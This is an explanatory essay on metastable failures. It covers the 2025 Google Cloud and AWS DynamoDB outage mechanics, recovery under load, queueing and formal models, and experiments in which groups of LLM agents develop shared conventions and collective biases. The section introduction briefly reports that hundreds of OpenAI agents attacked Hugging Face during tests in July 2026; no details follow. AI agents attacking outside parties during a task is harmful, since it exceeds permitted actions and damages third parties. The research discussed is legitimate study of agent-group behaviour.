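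### A crash that the rollout could not find

Google Cloud failed worldwide on 12 June 2025. Google's full incident report, which a customer reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes three separate problems, and only the last depended on scale. Times are Pacific unless marked otherwise.

The outage began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released them region by region. The faulty part of the new code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. That code also had no error handling for missing data.

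The rollout missed the fault because it never included a policy with blank fields, which caused the crash. By 12 June the new code was in every region, and two weeks of release had not exposed the fault, though one server and one bad policy would have been enough. Google says it would have caught the fault in its test environment if it had put the new checks behind a feature flag, a switch that enables a feature gradually. That seems right only if someone had also tried a policy with blank fields there.

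At about 10:45 a.m. on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered Service Control's database. Google copies these policies to every region within seconds because quotas apply globally. Service Control therefore crashed everywhere at nearly the same time, and crashed again whenever it restarted.

The fast copying determined how many customers the crash affected, but a single region would have crashed in the same way. Sending the policy to one region and waiting ten minutes would probably have contained the damage, since Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes of the first crashes. Google has promised to copy such data in steps, though this means regions will briefly apply different quotas.

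### The restart herd in us-central1

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and by about 11:30 a.m. they had used an off switch to disable the new checks in every region. They applied this fix without difficulty, whereas OpenAI's engineers had been unable to reach their overloaded control plane in December 2024.

Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, including us-central1 in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control all needed the same policy table and overloaded the database that held it. Service Control had no randomised exponential backoff, which would have spread out their requests.

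In a preliminary report, Google (2025) put the start of the outage at 10:49 a.m. All regions except us-central1 recovered within two hours, by 12:48 p.m., and us-central1 recovered after three hours, at 1:49 p.m. The full report gives about 2 hours 40 minutes for us-central1 and doesn't explain the difference. Some products took longer, and the last to recover was a service for running AI models, at 6:18 p.m., according to the status updates collected in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). One of those updates described us-central1 as "mostly recovered" at 12:30 p.m., more than an hour before the outage there ended.

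Google doesn't say why only larger regions had this problem. If each region's database had grown in proportion to its number of Service Control copies, large and small regions should have been about equally overloaded. Perhaps the databases in the larger regions had not grown enough, or a single table could not use the extra capacity. In either case, a test of the off switch in a small region would have passed. An ordinary rollback in us-central1 might also have succeeded if it had restarted the copies a few at a time.

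The overload may have been metastable. The faulty code was off by about 11:30, yet us-central1 remained degraded for roughly two more hours. Backoff affects only retries, so Google's explanation implies that copies that failed to start were retrying and adding to the load. Engineers ended the overload by limiting how many copies could start and by sending some traffic to databases that span several regions. But the database might eventually have cleared the backlog on its own, and the limit on new copies must also have slowed the recovery somewhat.

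### How DynamoDB lost its addresses

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage of 19–20 October 2025 to the automation that maintains the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The outage did not begin with a faulty release. In this automation, a program called the Planner decides which load balancers should receive traffic, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, write the Planner's plans into DNS.

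Shortly before 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan, and the slow one overwrote that with its older plan. The second Enactor then deleted old plans, including the one that had just come into use. DynamoDB's address no longer pointed to any servers, and the records were in a state that no Enactor could repair.

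Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) remarks that technology that improves reliability hurt AWS in this case. AWS ran three Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but running more than one made it possible for one Enactor to overwrite another's work. The fault required an unlikely coincidence between two Enactors, so a canary could easily have run for months without triggering it.

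Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Programs were able to reconnect over the next 15 minutes as their cached DNS answers expired. DynamoDB was unavailable for less than three hours, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not fully recover until that afternoon.

### Too many leases at once

EC2 runs customers' virtual machines, called instances, on AWS's physical servers. The DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) holds a lease on each server and must check the server's state every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks use DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 p.m., and the leases expired over the next two and a half hours. Instances that were already running continued normally, but EC2 doesn't place new ones on a server without a lease.

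When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., DWFM tried to establish new leases with servers across the fleet. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and DWFM queued more. It entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse" and could make no progress, even though DynamoDB was working again.

AWS doesn't publish the number of servers or the time limits, so the following figures are invented. Suppose one DWFM host manages 10,000 servers, can do the work for 20 new leases a second, and abandons any attempt that takes longer than 300 seconds. Suppose also that it divides its time equally among all open attempts, so they all finish together.

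| Servers that need a lease at the same time | Time needed to finish | Leases established |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 5 seconds | 100 |
| 500 (5%) | 25 seconds | 500 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 250 seconds | 5,000 |
| 7,000 (70%) | 350 seconds | 0 |
| 10,000 (100%) | 500 seconds | 0 |

The limit is 20 × 300, or 6,000 servers. Above it, the host does much of the work for every lease, discards it all after 300 seconds and starts again, so its goodput is zero even though it is fully busy. In general, if a host can establish *μ* leases a second and abandons attempts after *T* seconds, it recovers by itself only if fewer than *μT* servers need a lease at once. Normally few servers do, because the host renews leases before they expire.

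The length of the DynamoDB outage therefore also affected how quickly DWFM could recover. If the host's 10,000 leases had expired at a steady rate over the 2 hours and 37 minutes before DynamoDB returned, more than 6,000 would have expired after about 94 minutes. After an outage shorter than that, DWFM would have recovered within five minutes.

The example exaggerates how sudden the collapse is. A host that handled servers one at a time would establish the first 6,000 leases in time and could establish the rest on later attempts. AWS does not describe how DWFM divided its time, but it says that clearing the queues reduced processing times, which suggests that a long queue slowed the work and made further timeouts more likely.

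Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the real problem in a retry storm is scheduling, the order in which a system does its work, though the standard response is to cut client load. The lease example is also a scheduling problem. If the host opened only 2,000 attempts at a time, each group would take 100 seconds, and all 10,000 servers would have leases after 500 seconds without any extra capacity.

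AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Engineers tried several remedies, which AWS does not describe, before they throttled incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected DWFM hosts. The restarts cleared old attempts from the queues, but the servers still needed leases. By 5:28 a.m., DWFM had leases on every server in the region. Because the engineers took both steps together, it is hard to tell how much each helped.

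This is a clearer case of metastable failure than either Kinesis outage. The trigger ended at 2:25 a.m., but the collapse lasted almost two hours longer, and AWS describes the loop of timeouts and retries that sustained it. It is still unclear whether DWFM would have recovered on its own if the engineers had waited longer.

### The backlog reaches other systems

After the leases recovered, hours of delayed changes overloaded Network Manager, which distributes the network settings of new instances. By 6:21 a.m. it had fallen behind, so customers could start new instances, but those instances lacked a working network connection. Engineers reduced its load, and the delays returned to normal by 10:36 a.m.

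Meanwhile, AWS's Network Load Balancer service was putting new instances into use before their network settings had arrived. Health checks on working machines failed and then passed, so the service repeatedly removed and restored capacity. This increased the load on the health-check system, which slowed and began directing traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Some applications then had too few servers for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off this automatic failover, which restored all healthy capacity.

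The health-check failures also caused some of the machines behind Lambda to be terminated, and they could not easily be replaced because EC2 was still having trouble starting instances. Lambda's engineers held back less urgent work to leave capacity for requests where a customer was waiting for a response.

Engineers began relaxing EC2's request limits at 11:23 a.m., and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m. It had been impaired for 14 hours, more than 11 of them after DynamoDB's records were restored.

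### What staged restarts would have changed

A staged restart brings machines back in groups, and an admission limit caps how much recovery work runs at once. Neither would have prevented Google's crash or the loss of DynamoDB's addresses. They might have let Service Control in us-central1 recover about an hour earlier, when the other regions did. They could have saved more time at AWS, where DWFM took three hours to restore its leases after DynamoDB returned. Network Manager's backlog would also have been smaller, but still considerable, because the DynamoDB outage alone had delayed changes for more than two and a half hours.

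A limit can be too high or too low. In the lease example, a limit of 8,000 open attempts would not prevent the collapse, and admitting only one server a second would make recovery take nearly three hours. Engineers may not know the right limit during an outage, particularly if the system is slower than usual. A limit that tightens as the queue grows is safer because it responds to the system's actual speed. AWS plans to add this kind of limit to the systems that distribute EC2's data, which presumably include Network Manager.

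Randomised backoff needs no central limit, but as with retries, the delays have to be long enough. In the example, they would have to spread the work of the 10,000 servers over at least 500 seconds.

Google's engineers deliberately slowed a recovery in October 2026, after a power failure at a data centre in Britain. Google Cloud (2026) reports that power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m. British time, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and had to repair themselves. The engineers held back services that would have made the repairs harder and began gradually readmitting traffic at 11:45 a.m. Google's cloud services were available again by 12:11 p.m., although some virtual machines took longer. No one can know whether a faster return would have caused a second failure. Earlier that morning, however, traffic had moved automatically from the failed data centre to neighbouring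 ones, using up their spare capacity and causing errors across the region.

### What a small rehearsal can establish

Rehearsing a recovery on a few servers can show whether the procedure works at all, which is valuable because AWS had no procedure for DWFM. Engineers can also use the rehearsal to measure how much work each server's recovery takes. If they let the leases of 500 servers expire on the example host, it would restore them in 25 seconds, well within the 300-second limit. The rehearsal would pass, and the engineers would learn that the host establishes 20 leases a second. They could then calculate that 10,000 leases would take 500 seconds, which exceeds the limit.

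This calculation assumes that the host works as fast with 10,000 open attempts as with 500. If a long queue slows it down, the true limit is lower than 6,000, and the small rehearsal doesn't show how much lower.

The choice of servers matters as much as their number. Suppose AWS had 20 such hosts, managing 200,000 servers in total. A rehearsal on 5% of the servers, spread evenly, would give each host 500 leases to restore, and every host would succeed. If engineers instead chose all the servers of one host, still 5% of the fleet, that host would have to restore 10,000 leases and would collapse. Customers would lose only some capacity for new instances during such a test, because running instances don't need a current lease. Google's equivalent would be to move traffic away from a large region and then restart every copy of Service Control there at once.

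Even a full-size test of one host would miss an overload in a dependency that all the hosts share, such as DynamoDB. It would also produce only a twentieth of the backlog that later reached Network Manager. The test would have to run until the leases expired, just as a test at OpenAI would have to run until the DNS caches expired.

The power failure in Britain affected Apigee Edge, a service for managing the interfaces between programs. Google Cloud says that clusters with only one machine in the failed data centre recovered automatically. Engineers had to restore clusters with several machines there by hand, because the automatic replacement system could not handle simultaneous losses. Every cluster would have passed a drill that switched off one machine at a time. Google plans to expand its regular tests of recovery from a full power loss. AWS is adding tests of DWFM's recovery to its existing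 scale tests, but does not say whether the new tests will include all of a host's leases expiring together.

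## Load tests and models that look for these failures in advance

Engineers can look for metastable failures in advance by deliberately overloading the real service or a model of it. The real service contains every feedback loop, including those nobody has noticed, but each test covers only one set of conditions. A model can cover thousands of conditions in minutes, but it leaves out any loop that its builders didn't include.

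### A load test at Twitter

Peak load tests send a service more traffic than usual to expose problems before a real surge does. Huang and colleagues describe a test on a busy day at Twitter that left a core service in a metastable state. The service had run for several years, with frequent deployments and regular stress tests, and its engineers had tuned it well.

The feedback loop involved garbage collection, in which a running program finds and frees memory it no longer needs. Every unfinished request keeps some data in memory. The test lengthened the queue of these requests, so garbage collection had more data to go through and took more processor time. That left less time for processing requests, so they finished more slowly and the queue grew even longer.

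The load peaked about 48 minutes into the published record, and the request success rate began to fall. When the success rate dropped below the service's target, operators received an alert. They turned away part of the load at about 83 minutes and more at 106. For the next 12 minutes, the load was over 20% lower than just before the peak, but garbage collection was busier and the queue was more than 50% longer. Shedding enough load eventually stopped the decline, but the service stayed below its target until operators restarted it.

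The evidence for the loop comes partly from three ordinary days without a test. Longer queues correlated with longer garbage collection, even when the load was about the same, and longer garbage collection correlated with slower responses. However, the researchers did not measure queue length directly. They calculated it with Little's law, by which the average number of requests in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each request spends there. At a fixed arrival rate, a queue length calculated this way is proportional to the response time. The two correlations are therefore nearly the same, and neither shows what causes what. The laboratory version of this failure is important because the researchers recorded when each request arrived and finished.

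The failure never came close to an outage, partly because operators were watching and responded quickly. Similar incidents happened many times. Engineers variously sped up the services behind this one, changed its memory settings or added servers. These changes helped the service withstand a surge as large as the one in the test, but they did not remove the loop.

This loop seems to need a high load on each server rather than a large fleet, because each server cleans up its own memory. A canary server with an ordinary share of the load would have looked healthy, but engineers might have reproduced the failure by sending that one server much more traffic.

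### Three failures in the laboratory

Huang and colleagues reproduced the Twitter failure with a small Java program on one rented machine. Jobs arrived at random, and each took up about a megabyte of memory. The researchers paused all processing to let jobs pile up. At high arrival rates, even a short pause left the program permanently overloaded, while at low rates it recovered from all but the longest pauses. Raising its memory limit from 256 to 384 megabytes let it survive longer pauses and higher rates, but a large enough disturbance could still overload it permanently.

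To study a retry storm, the researchers ran MongoDB, a widely used database, on three servers. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers temporarily took away most of the main server's processor time.

| Normal requests per second | Processor time removed | Length of the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
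| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients made up to 20,000 attempts a second and goodput fell by about 90%, to 600 requests a second. Each run lasted 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. The paper shows only one run for each setting, so the small difference between the settings that recovered and failed may be partly due to chance. Still, an engineer who had tested only the first setting would have had little warning that the second would fail.

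The third reproduction was the cache failure described earlier. Testing every combination of the settings that matter in such experiments would take too long. Ten values each for load, fault size, fault duration, time limit and number of retries give 100,000 combinations. At 500 seconds per combination, one test system would need about 19 months to run them all.

### Using cheap models to choose expensive tests

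*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools for narrowing this search. An engineer first writes a short description of the service that covers only the number of requests it can work on at once, the time each one takes, the length of the queue and the clients' retry policy. In the paper's example, a server can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. The queue holds up to 150 requests, and clients retry after five seconds, up to five times.

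The quickest tool maps the service's behaviour within milliseconds. One axis shows the number of queued requests and the other the number waiting to be retried. An arrow at each point shows the most likely next change. The arrows lead back towards an empty queue when the queue is short and few retries are waiting. Beyond about 40 queued requests and 30 waiting retries, they lead towards a full queue, where the service gets stuck.

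A rough calculation gives a similar boundary. If the server processes 10 requests a second, a request queued behind 50 others waits about five seconds, which is about when its client gives up. If the queue could hold only 35 requests, the wait would be about 3.5 seconds and most answers would arrive in time.

The researchers checked this with a simulation that follows individual requests. They raised the load from 5 to 15 requests a second for ten simulated minutes, lowered it again and watched for another 30 minutes. The service recovered with a queue limit of 35 but not with 150. The shorter queue sacrifices little capacity in a surge this long, because about 3,000 more requests arrive than the server can answer, even before retries, and the longer queue would hold only 115 more of them.

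Two theorems by Huang and colleagues help explain why the surge had to be large and long. According to the first, a trigger smaller than the spare capacity cannot cause a metastable failure, so a surge here would have to add at least 5 requests a second. The second gives the point at which removing the trigger no longer helps. In this example, that happens once retries have doubled the load, because the normal 5 requests a second then become 10, as many as the server can answer. If an operator ends the surge before then, the service should recover.

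The next tool is an emulator, which takes hours to run. It uses real AWS servers and network software but replaces the service with a program that waits for a realistic time before answering. The emulated service also failed to recover, but the share of its requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason.

The last step is to stress-test the real service with settings that the models predict will make it fail. Isaacs and colleagues accept that the models have little practical value to an operator until such a test confirms them. They report using the tools on AWS's control-plane services, but their published example goes only as far as emulation. They acknowledge that memory use and garbage collection can be very complicated to model, so these tools could easily have missed the Twitter failure.

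### The mathematics of a retry storm

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, by the same six researchers, develops the theory behind the map. In its main example, as before, the server can answer 10 requests a second but normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. Ten minutes after a 200-second surge to 20 requests a second, the simulated queue was still full.

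The model describes the service by two numbers, *u*, the number of requests at the server, and *v*, the number waiting to be retried. These numbers change at random times, with probabilities that depend only on their current values, so the model is a continuous-time Markov chain.

A new request times out if the server completes too few of the earlier ones within nine seconds. In the model, the number it completes in that time follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, with an average of 90. A new request has less than a 1% chance of timing out when there are 65 requests at the server, about 16% when there are 80, 53% when there are 90 and 87% when there are 100. Each extra request adds only a tenth of a second to the wait, but the service goes from almost no timeouts to mostly timeouts over a fairly narrow range of queue lengths.

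Retries then add to the load. In the model, the queue grows on average when

9.5 + 0.75*v*/9 > 10.

The left side adds new requests to retries. The factor of 0.75 reflects the limit of three retries, since a request can fail four times but returns to the queue after only the first three. With 9.5 new requests a second, the queue grows when more than six retries are waiting. If the operator cuts new requests to 8 a second, the queue grows only when more than 24 are waiting. The example allows at most 20 to wait, so at this lower rate the queue shrinks on average whatever its length. A simulation at 8 requests a second also recovered quickly.

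This prediction is more useful during an outage than the stable-capacity theorem described earlier. With three retries, the theorem guarantees recovery only below 2.5 requests a second, because it covers the case where every request uses all its retries. An operator who relied on it would turn away 74% of new requests, but 16% should be enough according to the model. A service that lets more than 20 requests wait to be retried might need to turn away more, though.

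The basic model did not match the simulation well, so the researchers adjusted it. They simulated the service 100 times from an empty queue and 100 times from a full one, then searched for the arrival rate and time limit that brought the model closest to the average results. This took about 16 minutes. The adjusted model had a time limit of 10.54 seconds instead of 9, and it followed the simulation closely. But the researchers compared the two at the same settings they had used to fit the model, so the close match is weaker evidence about its predictions for other settings. They also treated the simulation as the truth and reported no measurements from a running service.

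A second example has two servers in a row. The second server can answer 2.8 requests a second, and clients send only 0.5, so it is normally about 18% busy. The map of the system's behaviour looked stable, but a fuller calculation showed that the system could take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to lose the effects of its starting state. Retries probably explain much of this. The settings allow six attempts at the first server and four at the second. If these multiply, one request can become 24, raising the load to as much as 12 requests a second.

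The paper calls a system *metastable* if it has at least two conditions, such as an empty queue and a full one, that it enters quickly and leaves only after a very long time. Even a full queue eventually drains in this model, whereas *Modeling Metastability* requires the trigger's effect to last forever. A service can therefore be metastable under one definition but not the other. This difference matters in a proof but not to an operator, who cannot wait four months for a queue to drain.

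*Formal Analysis* also bears on Marc Brooker's objection that Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their 2021 paper. Physicists have long studied metastability, for example in water vapour that stays a gas until something makes it condense, and *Formal Analysis* takes much of its mathematics from that tradition, which supports Brooker. But the textbook queue model has no retries and is always either stable or unstable, never metastable. According to *Formal Analysis*, this partly explains why queueing theorists had paid the subject so little attention.

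### Searching for loops other than retries

Farahbakhsh and colleagues wanted a description general enough to include failures that nobody has seen yet. In *Modeling Metastability*, they represent a system as a network through which units of work, called tokens, move in rounds. Some parts of the network create tokens, some hold them for a round, and some copy them. Others subtract one stream of tokens from another to represent two activities competing for the same capacity.

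In one model of a retry storm, a server handles three requests a round and its queue holds ten. When more than four requests are waiting, the system sends up to three copies of requests each round. A burst of eight requests clears, but a burst of ten never does, even if users send no more requests, because three copies join the queue each round while the server handles three requests.

The method finds such states by applying the two-copy comparison described earlier to every state the model can reach. If the two copies can repeat a cycle of states in which their outputs sometimes differ, the trigger has left a lasting effect. This search finds every metastable state in the model, but the number of pairs of states to compare grows quickly. The retry example has at most 176 states and about 31,000 pairs. A system with three queues of 1,000 tokens each would have about a billion states and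 a billion billion pairs.

The paper's other examples show how an ordinary load test could miss a failure. One small system fails only after receiving exactly five tokens in one round and four in the next. In another, a moderate input of about four to six tokens causes a runaway increase in output, while an input of more than nine tokens permanently reduces it. A test that jumped straight to the highest load would find the reduction but miss the runaway increase. The researchers invented these systems to show what is possible, and the paper does not apply the search to a production system.

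### Does metastable mean overloaded?

Huang and colleagues define a metastable failure as one in which load stays at or above capacity after the trigger has gone. They classify failures by whether the trigger, and then the feedback loop, raised the load or lowered the capacity. In a failure at Twitter, for example, the trigger raised the load and the loop lowered the capacity. Isaacs and colleagues also define these failures as a form of lasting congestion.

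In their 2026 paper, Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that overload is only a symptom. They think the cause is the metastable fault described earlier, a cycle of components that destabilise one another. They define this precisely by giving each component a *potential*, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and higher the further it is from one. A component's actions never raise its own potential, but they may raise a neighbour's or stop it from falling. If such harmful actions form a cycle, the system has a metastable fault.

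In the retry simulation described earlier, the server can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, and clients retry every four steps. The server's potential is the number of requests in its queue in excess of 35, and the clients' potential is the number of unanswered requests in excess of 20. The clients' threshold is 20 because, when *P* requests are unanswered, the server receives about 30 + *P*/4 requests per step, which exceeds 35 once *P* is greater than 20.

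Clients resend unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. When the server spends its time on copies of requests it has already answered, the clients' backlog does not shrink. A strong enough surge left the clients and server in this state, while a smaller one caused only a temporary backlog and a brief rise in completed work.

The researchers prove that a metastable failure requires such a cycle. Engineers could therefore rule the failure out by checking each pair of neighbouring components for harmful actions and then confirming that there is no cycle, which should be easier than analysing the whole system at once. The proof assumes that each component has a suitable potential and can stabilise when its neighbours do. The researchers do not know whether every system that can stabilise itself has a suitable potential.

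Their main evidence against the overload definition is the gaming platform described earlier, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. They modelled the cluster manager and the servers in about 250 lines of code and ran the model 1,000 times with 40 servers. Within about three minutes they had a map showing one tendency towards a stable number of servers and another away from it. But they already had the company's internal report on the incident, so the model reproduced a known failure rather than predicting one.

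Proving that the redesigned manager recovers does not require knowing why servers miss their heartbeats, so an engineer could have designed this protection before the incident. The proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active, and that engineers have measured how long a server takes to wake. If waking takes longer in a real outage than in those measurements, the guarantee no longer holds.

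The gaming case is weaker evidence against the overload definition than the paper suggests, because overload made the remaining servers miss their heartbeats. Still, the most visible sign was the changing number of servers, and the proposed remedy changes the timing of commands rather than the load. *Modeling Metastability* has a clearer counterexample, a system that adds an extra burst to its output every two rounds forever without running short of capacity. That system is hypothetical, although the researchers say they have seen oscillations in their own data centres.

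The overload definition is useful during a test because operators can measure load and capacity. The causal definition is more useful to engineers reviewing a design, because they can look for a harmful cycle before there is any load to measure. It also gives operators a reason to watch for lasting oscillation, which an alert based only on average load could miss.

### What a good result can certify

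| Method | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Load test of the real service | The service recovers from the tested surge under that day's conditions | Other loads, faults and patterns of traffic |
| Laboratory reproduction | The mechanism works as described | Whether a particular production service is vulnerable |
| Queueing model or simulation | The described system recovers over a wide range of settings | Loops and limits missing from the description |
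| Emulation | The prediction holds on real servers and networks | What the real service does with each request |
| Proof | No failure of the defined kind can occur in the model | Whether the real system meets the assumptions |

A load test can reveal metastability only if it continues after the surge. Engineers have to return the load to normal, leave the service alone and see whether it recovers. If they stop at the peak and restart the servers, they learn how much load the service can handle but not whether it would have recovered without the restart. They also have to wait longer if the service empties its queue slowly.

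Models have a different weakness, which is that they can miss failures whose causes they leave out. Before the Kinesis outage of 2020, a queueing model of the service's front end could have included the request rate, retries and timeouts but not the operating system's thread limit. It would then have predicted a healthy service at any fleet size, whatever settings the engineers tried. A model of OpenAI's telemetry service would also have missed that service's failure unless it accounted for each node's requests taking more work in a larger cluster.

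A canary can supply some of these missing facts, such as how much work each request takes, how many threads each server uses and how often clients retry. A model can then calculate what these figures imply for the full fleet, and a load test can try the settings that look most dangerous.

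## Groups of AI agents: experiments and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task, often over many steps. Developers can measure how one agent behaves and calculate what a large group would do, as an engineer can count the threads on one server and work out the number for a larger fleet. But the calculation is reliable only if they know how agents affect one another. Experiments have found group effects that ordinary tests of one agent miss, and some of these effects depend on the number of agents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during what should have been separate tests.

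### A preference that appears only in the group

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether groups of agents develop shared conventions. It used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent receives a record of its last five games, but its instructions don't mention a group. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters.

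The researchers tried Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the whole group settled on one letter, although the game rewards only matches between pairs. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed after a similar number of games per agent, so group size made little difference.

The choices of single agents poorly predicted which letter would win. When the list contained only Q and M, agents with no earlier games picked the two about equally often, so testing one new agent would have shown no preference. But groups favoured one of the letters with each of the four models.

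The bias came from how agents reacted to their record of earlier games. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. After two mismatches, however, it favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such imbalances brought M's share of choices to about 56% in an agent's third game. Agents then met M more often, which led more of them to choose it, until the whole group used it.

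An experimenter could have found the imbalance by testing one agent, but only if they gave it these particular records. Testing a new agent would have produced a result that was correct for new agents but misleading about the group.

### From two agents to ten thousand

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements of this kind to predict how groups of different sizes would behave. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five games can have 1,365 different records. The researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word after each record, then simulated groups from these probabilities, which takes far less computing than running thousands of copies of a model. They report close agreement with direct runs, though the results for the largest groups come only from simulation.

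The experiments used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words, many of them about race, sex or age. Larger groups were more predictable. For example, a single GPT-4o agent had no clear preference between *White* and *African*, but *African* won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of the runs in four successively larger groups.

A small group can settle on either word through early luck. Suppose each agent starts by picking a word at random, and the weaker word wins only if at least 70% of the agents pick it. The weaker word reaches that share in 17% of groups of ten but in only about one in 25,000 groups of 100. In a large group the luck averages out, and the agents' slightly uneven reactions decide the outcome.

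The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between *short* and *tall*, to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between *Black* and *White*, so no single group size is large enough for every test. A very small group can even give the opposite result from a larger one. A single Llama agent prefers *straight* to *gay*, and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more.

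A pilot with a few agents can reveal a collective bias, but only if the experimenter repeats it many times. If one word wins in 63% of runs, the experimenter needs about 120 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, whereas a canary release is usually a single run.

Some groups behaved much as one would expect from their agents' individual behavior. Groups of 24 GPT-4o agents showed only mild collective effects. For six of the eleven word pairs, results for Phi-4 groups did not differ strongly from the predictions of a simple theory in which each agent has a fixed preference.

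Every group in the study consisted of copies of one model, which may have made the bias stronger. Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on *her* where GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on *his*, although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference. These tendencies might partly cancel out in a mixed group, but neither naming-game study tested mixed groups.

### What it takes to overturn a convention

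A convention persists because the agents remember past games. Once every agent remembers five successful games with the same name, the agents have little reason to try another. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups kept an established convention indefinitely, with an exception described below.

To see what would overturn a convention, the researchers added agents that always used the other letter. With Llama 3, one such agent in a group of 48, or 2%, was enough to overturn the weaker letter. With Llama 2, it could take 16 agents out of 24, or 67%. When there were too few to overturn the convention, the group settled into a mixture of the two letters. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

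The 2% and 67% are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five and played in a group twice as large. The committed agents also stayed throughout, so the experiment does not show whether the new convention would survive if they left. It probably would if it were the stronger of the two. With Llama 3.1, groups that had agreed on the weaker letter drifted to the stronger one even without committed agents.

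Flint and colleagues explain such differences with an equation for very large groups:

d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is the share of agents with record *k*, and *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with record *i* has record *k* after playing an agent with record *j*. The equation subtracts the share of agents leaving each record from the share arriving at it. For some combinations of model and words, only agreement on the stronger word is stable. For others, agreement on either word is stable, and a new group chooses the stronger word while a group that already uses the weaker one keeps it.

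This resembles metastability in the two-copy thought experiment, since two groups of the same agents can behave differently forever because of something in their past. The convention here is not a failure, because either name works equally well for the players. A harmful convention would be a failure, and removing whatever had started it would not help.

Flint Ashery and colleagues report that the collective bias survived changes to the prompt and to the letters. But in both studies agents earned points for matching, so the results do not show what happens without that incentive.

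### Larger groups that failed to agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found that large groups of agents with no reward for agreeing often failed to agree. Half the agents started with one opinion and half with another. The experimenters then picked agents one at a time, showed each a list of all the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier choices. The group size beyond which agreement became impractically slow depended on the model.

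| Model | Approximate limit on group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None found up to 1,000 |

The researchers describe each model by its *majority force*, β, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If *m* is the difference between the shares of the group that hold the two opinions, an agent supports the first opinion with probability

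*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

When 60% of the group holds the first opinion, *m* is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent has a 69% chance of supporting that opinion, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the chance is only 55% and the majority tends to shrink; the change from shrinking to growing occurs at β = 1.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, which is a real effect of scale. But part of the limit comes from defining agreement as unanimity. With β = 2, a large group settles at about 98% support for one opinion. At that level, a group of 20 would often have no dissenters, so it would soon be unanimous by chance. A group of 200 would have about four dissenters at any moment and would rarely be unanimous. The researchers' formula for unanimity requires β to be at least half the natural logarithm of the group size, or about 1.5 for 20 agents and 2.6 for 200. At β = 2, an operator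 who needed only 95% agreement would see no failure in either group.

The title's comparison with humans is also loose. It relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships one person can maintain (around 200), not of how many people can agree unanimously on an arbitrary opinion.

This failure depends on scale but doesn't appear to be metastable. When 150 Llama 3 agents could not agree, the experimenters split them into groups by opinion and repeated the process with each group. The groups that were small enough reached agreement, and a group of 25 agents reached it quickly.

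Varying the prompt across five wordings made little difference to the most advanced models and some difference to the weaker ones. The names of the opinions mattered more. Agents strongly preferred "yes" to "no", so the experimenters used meaningless letters and swapped them at random, although few decisions outside a laboratory have meaningless options.

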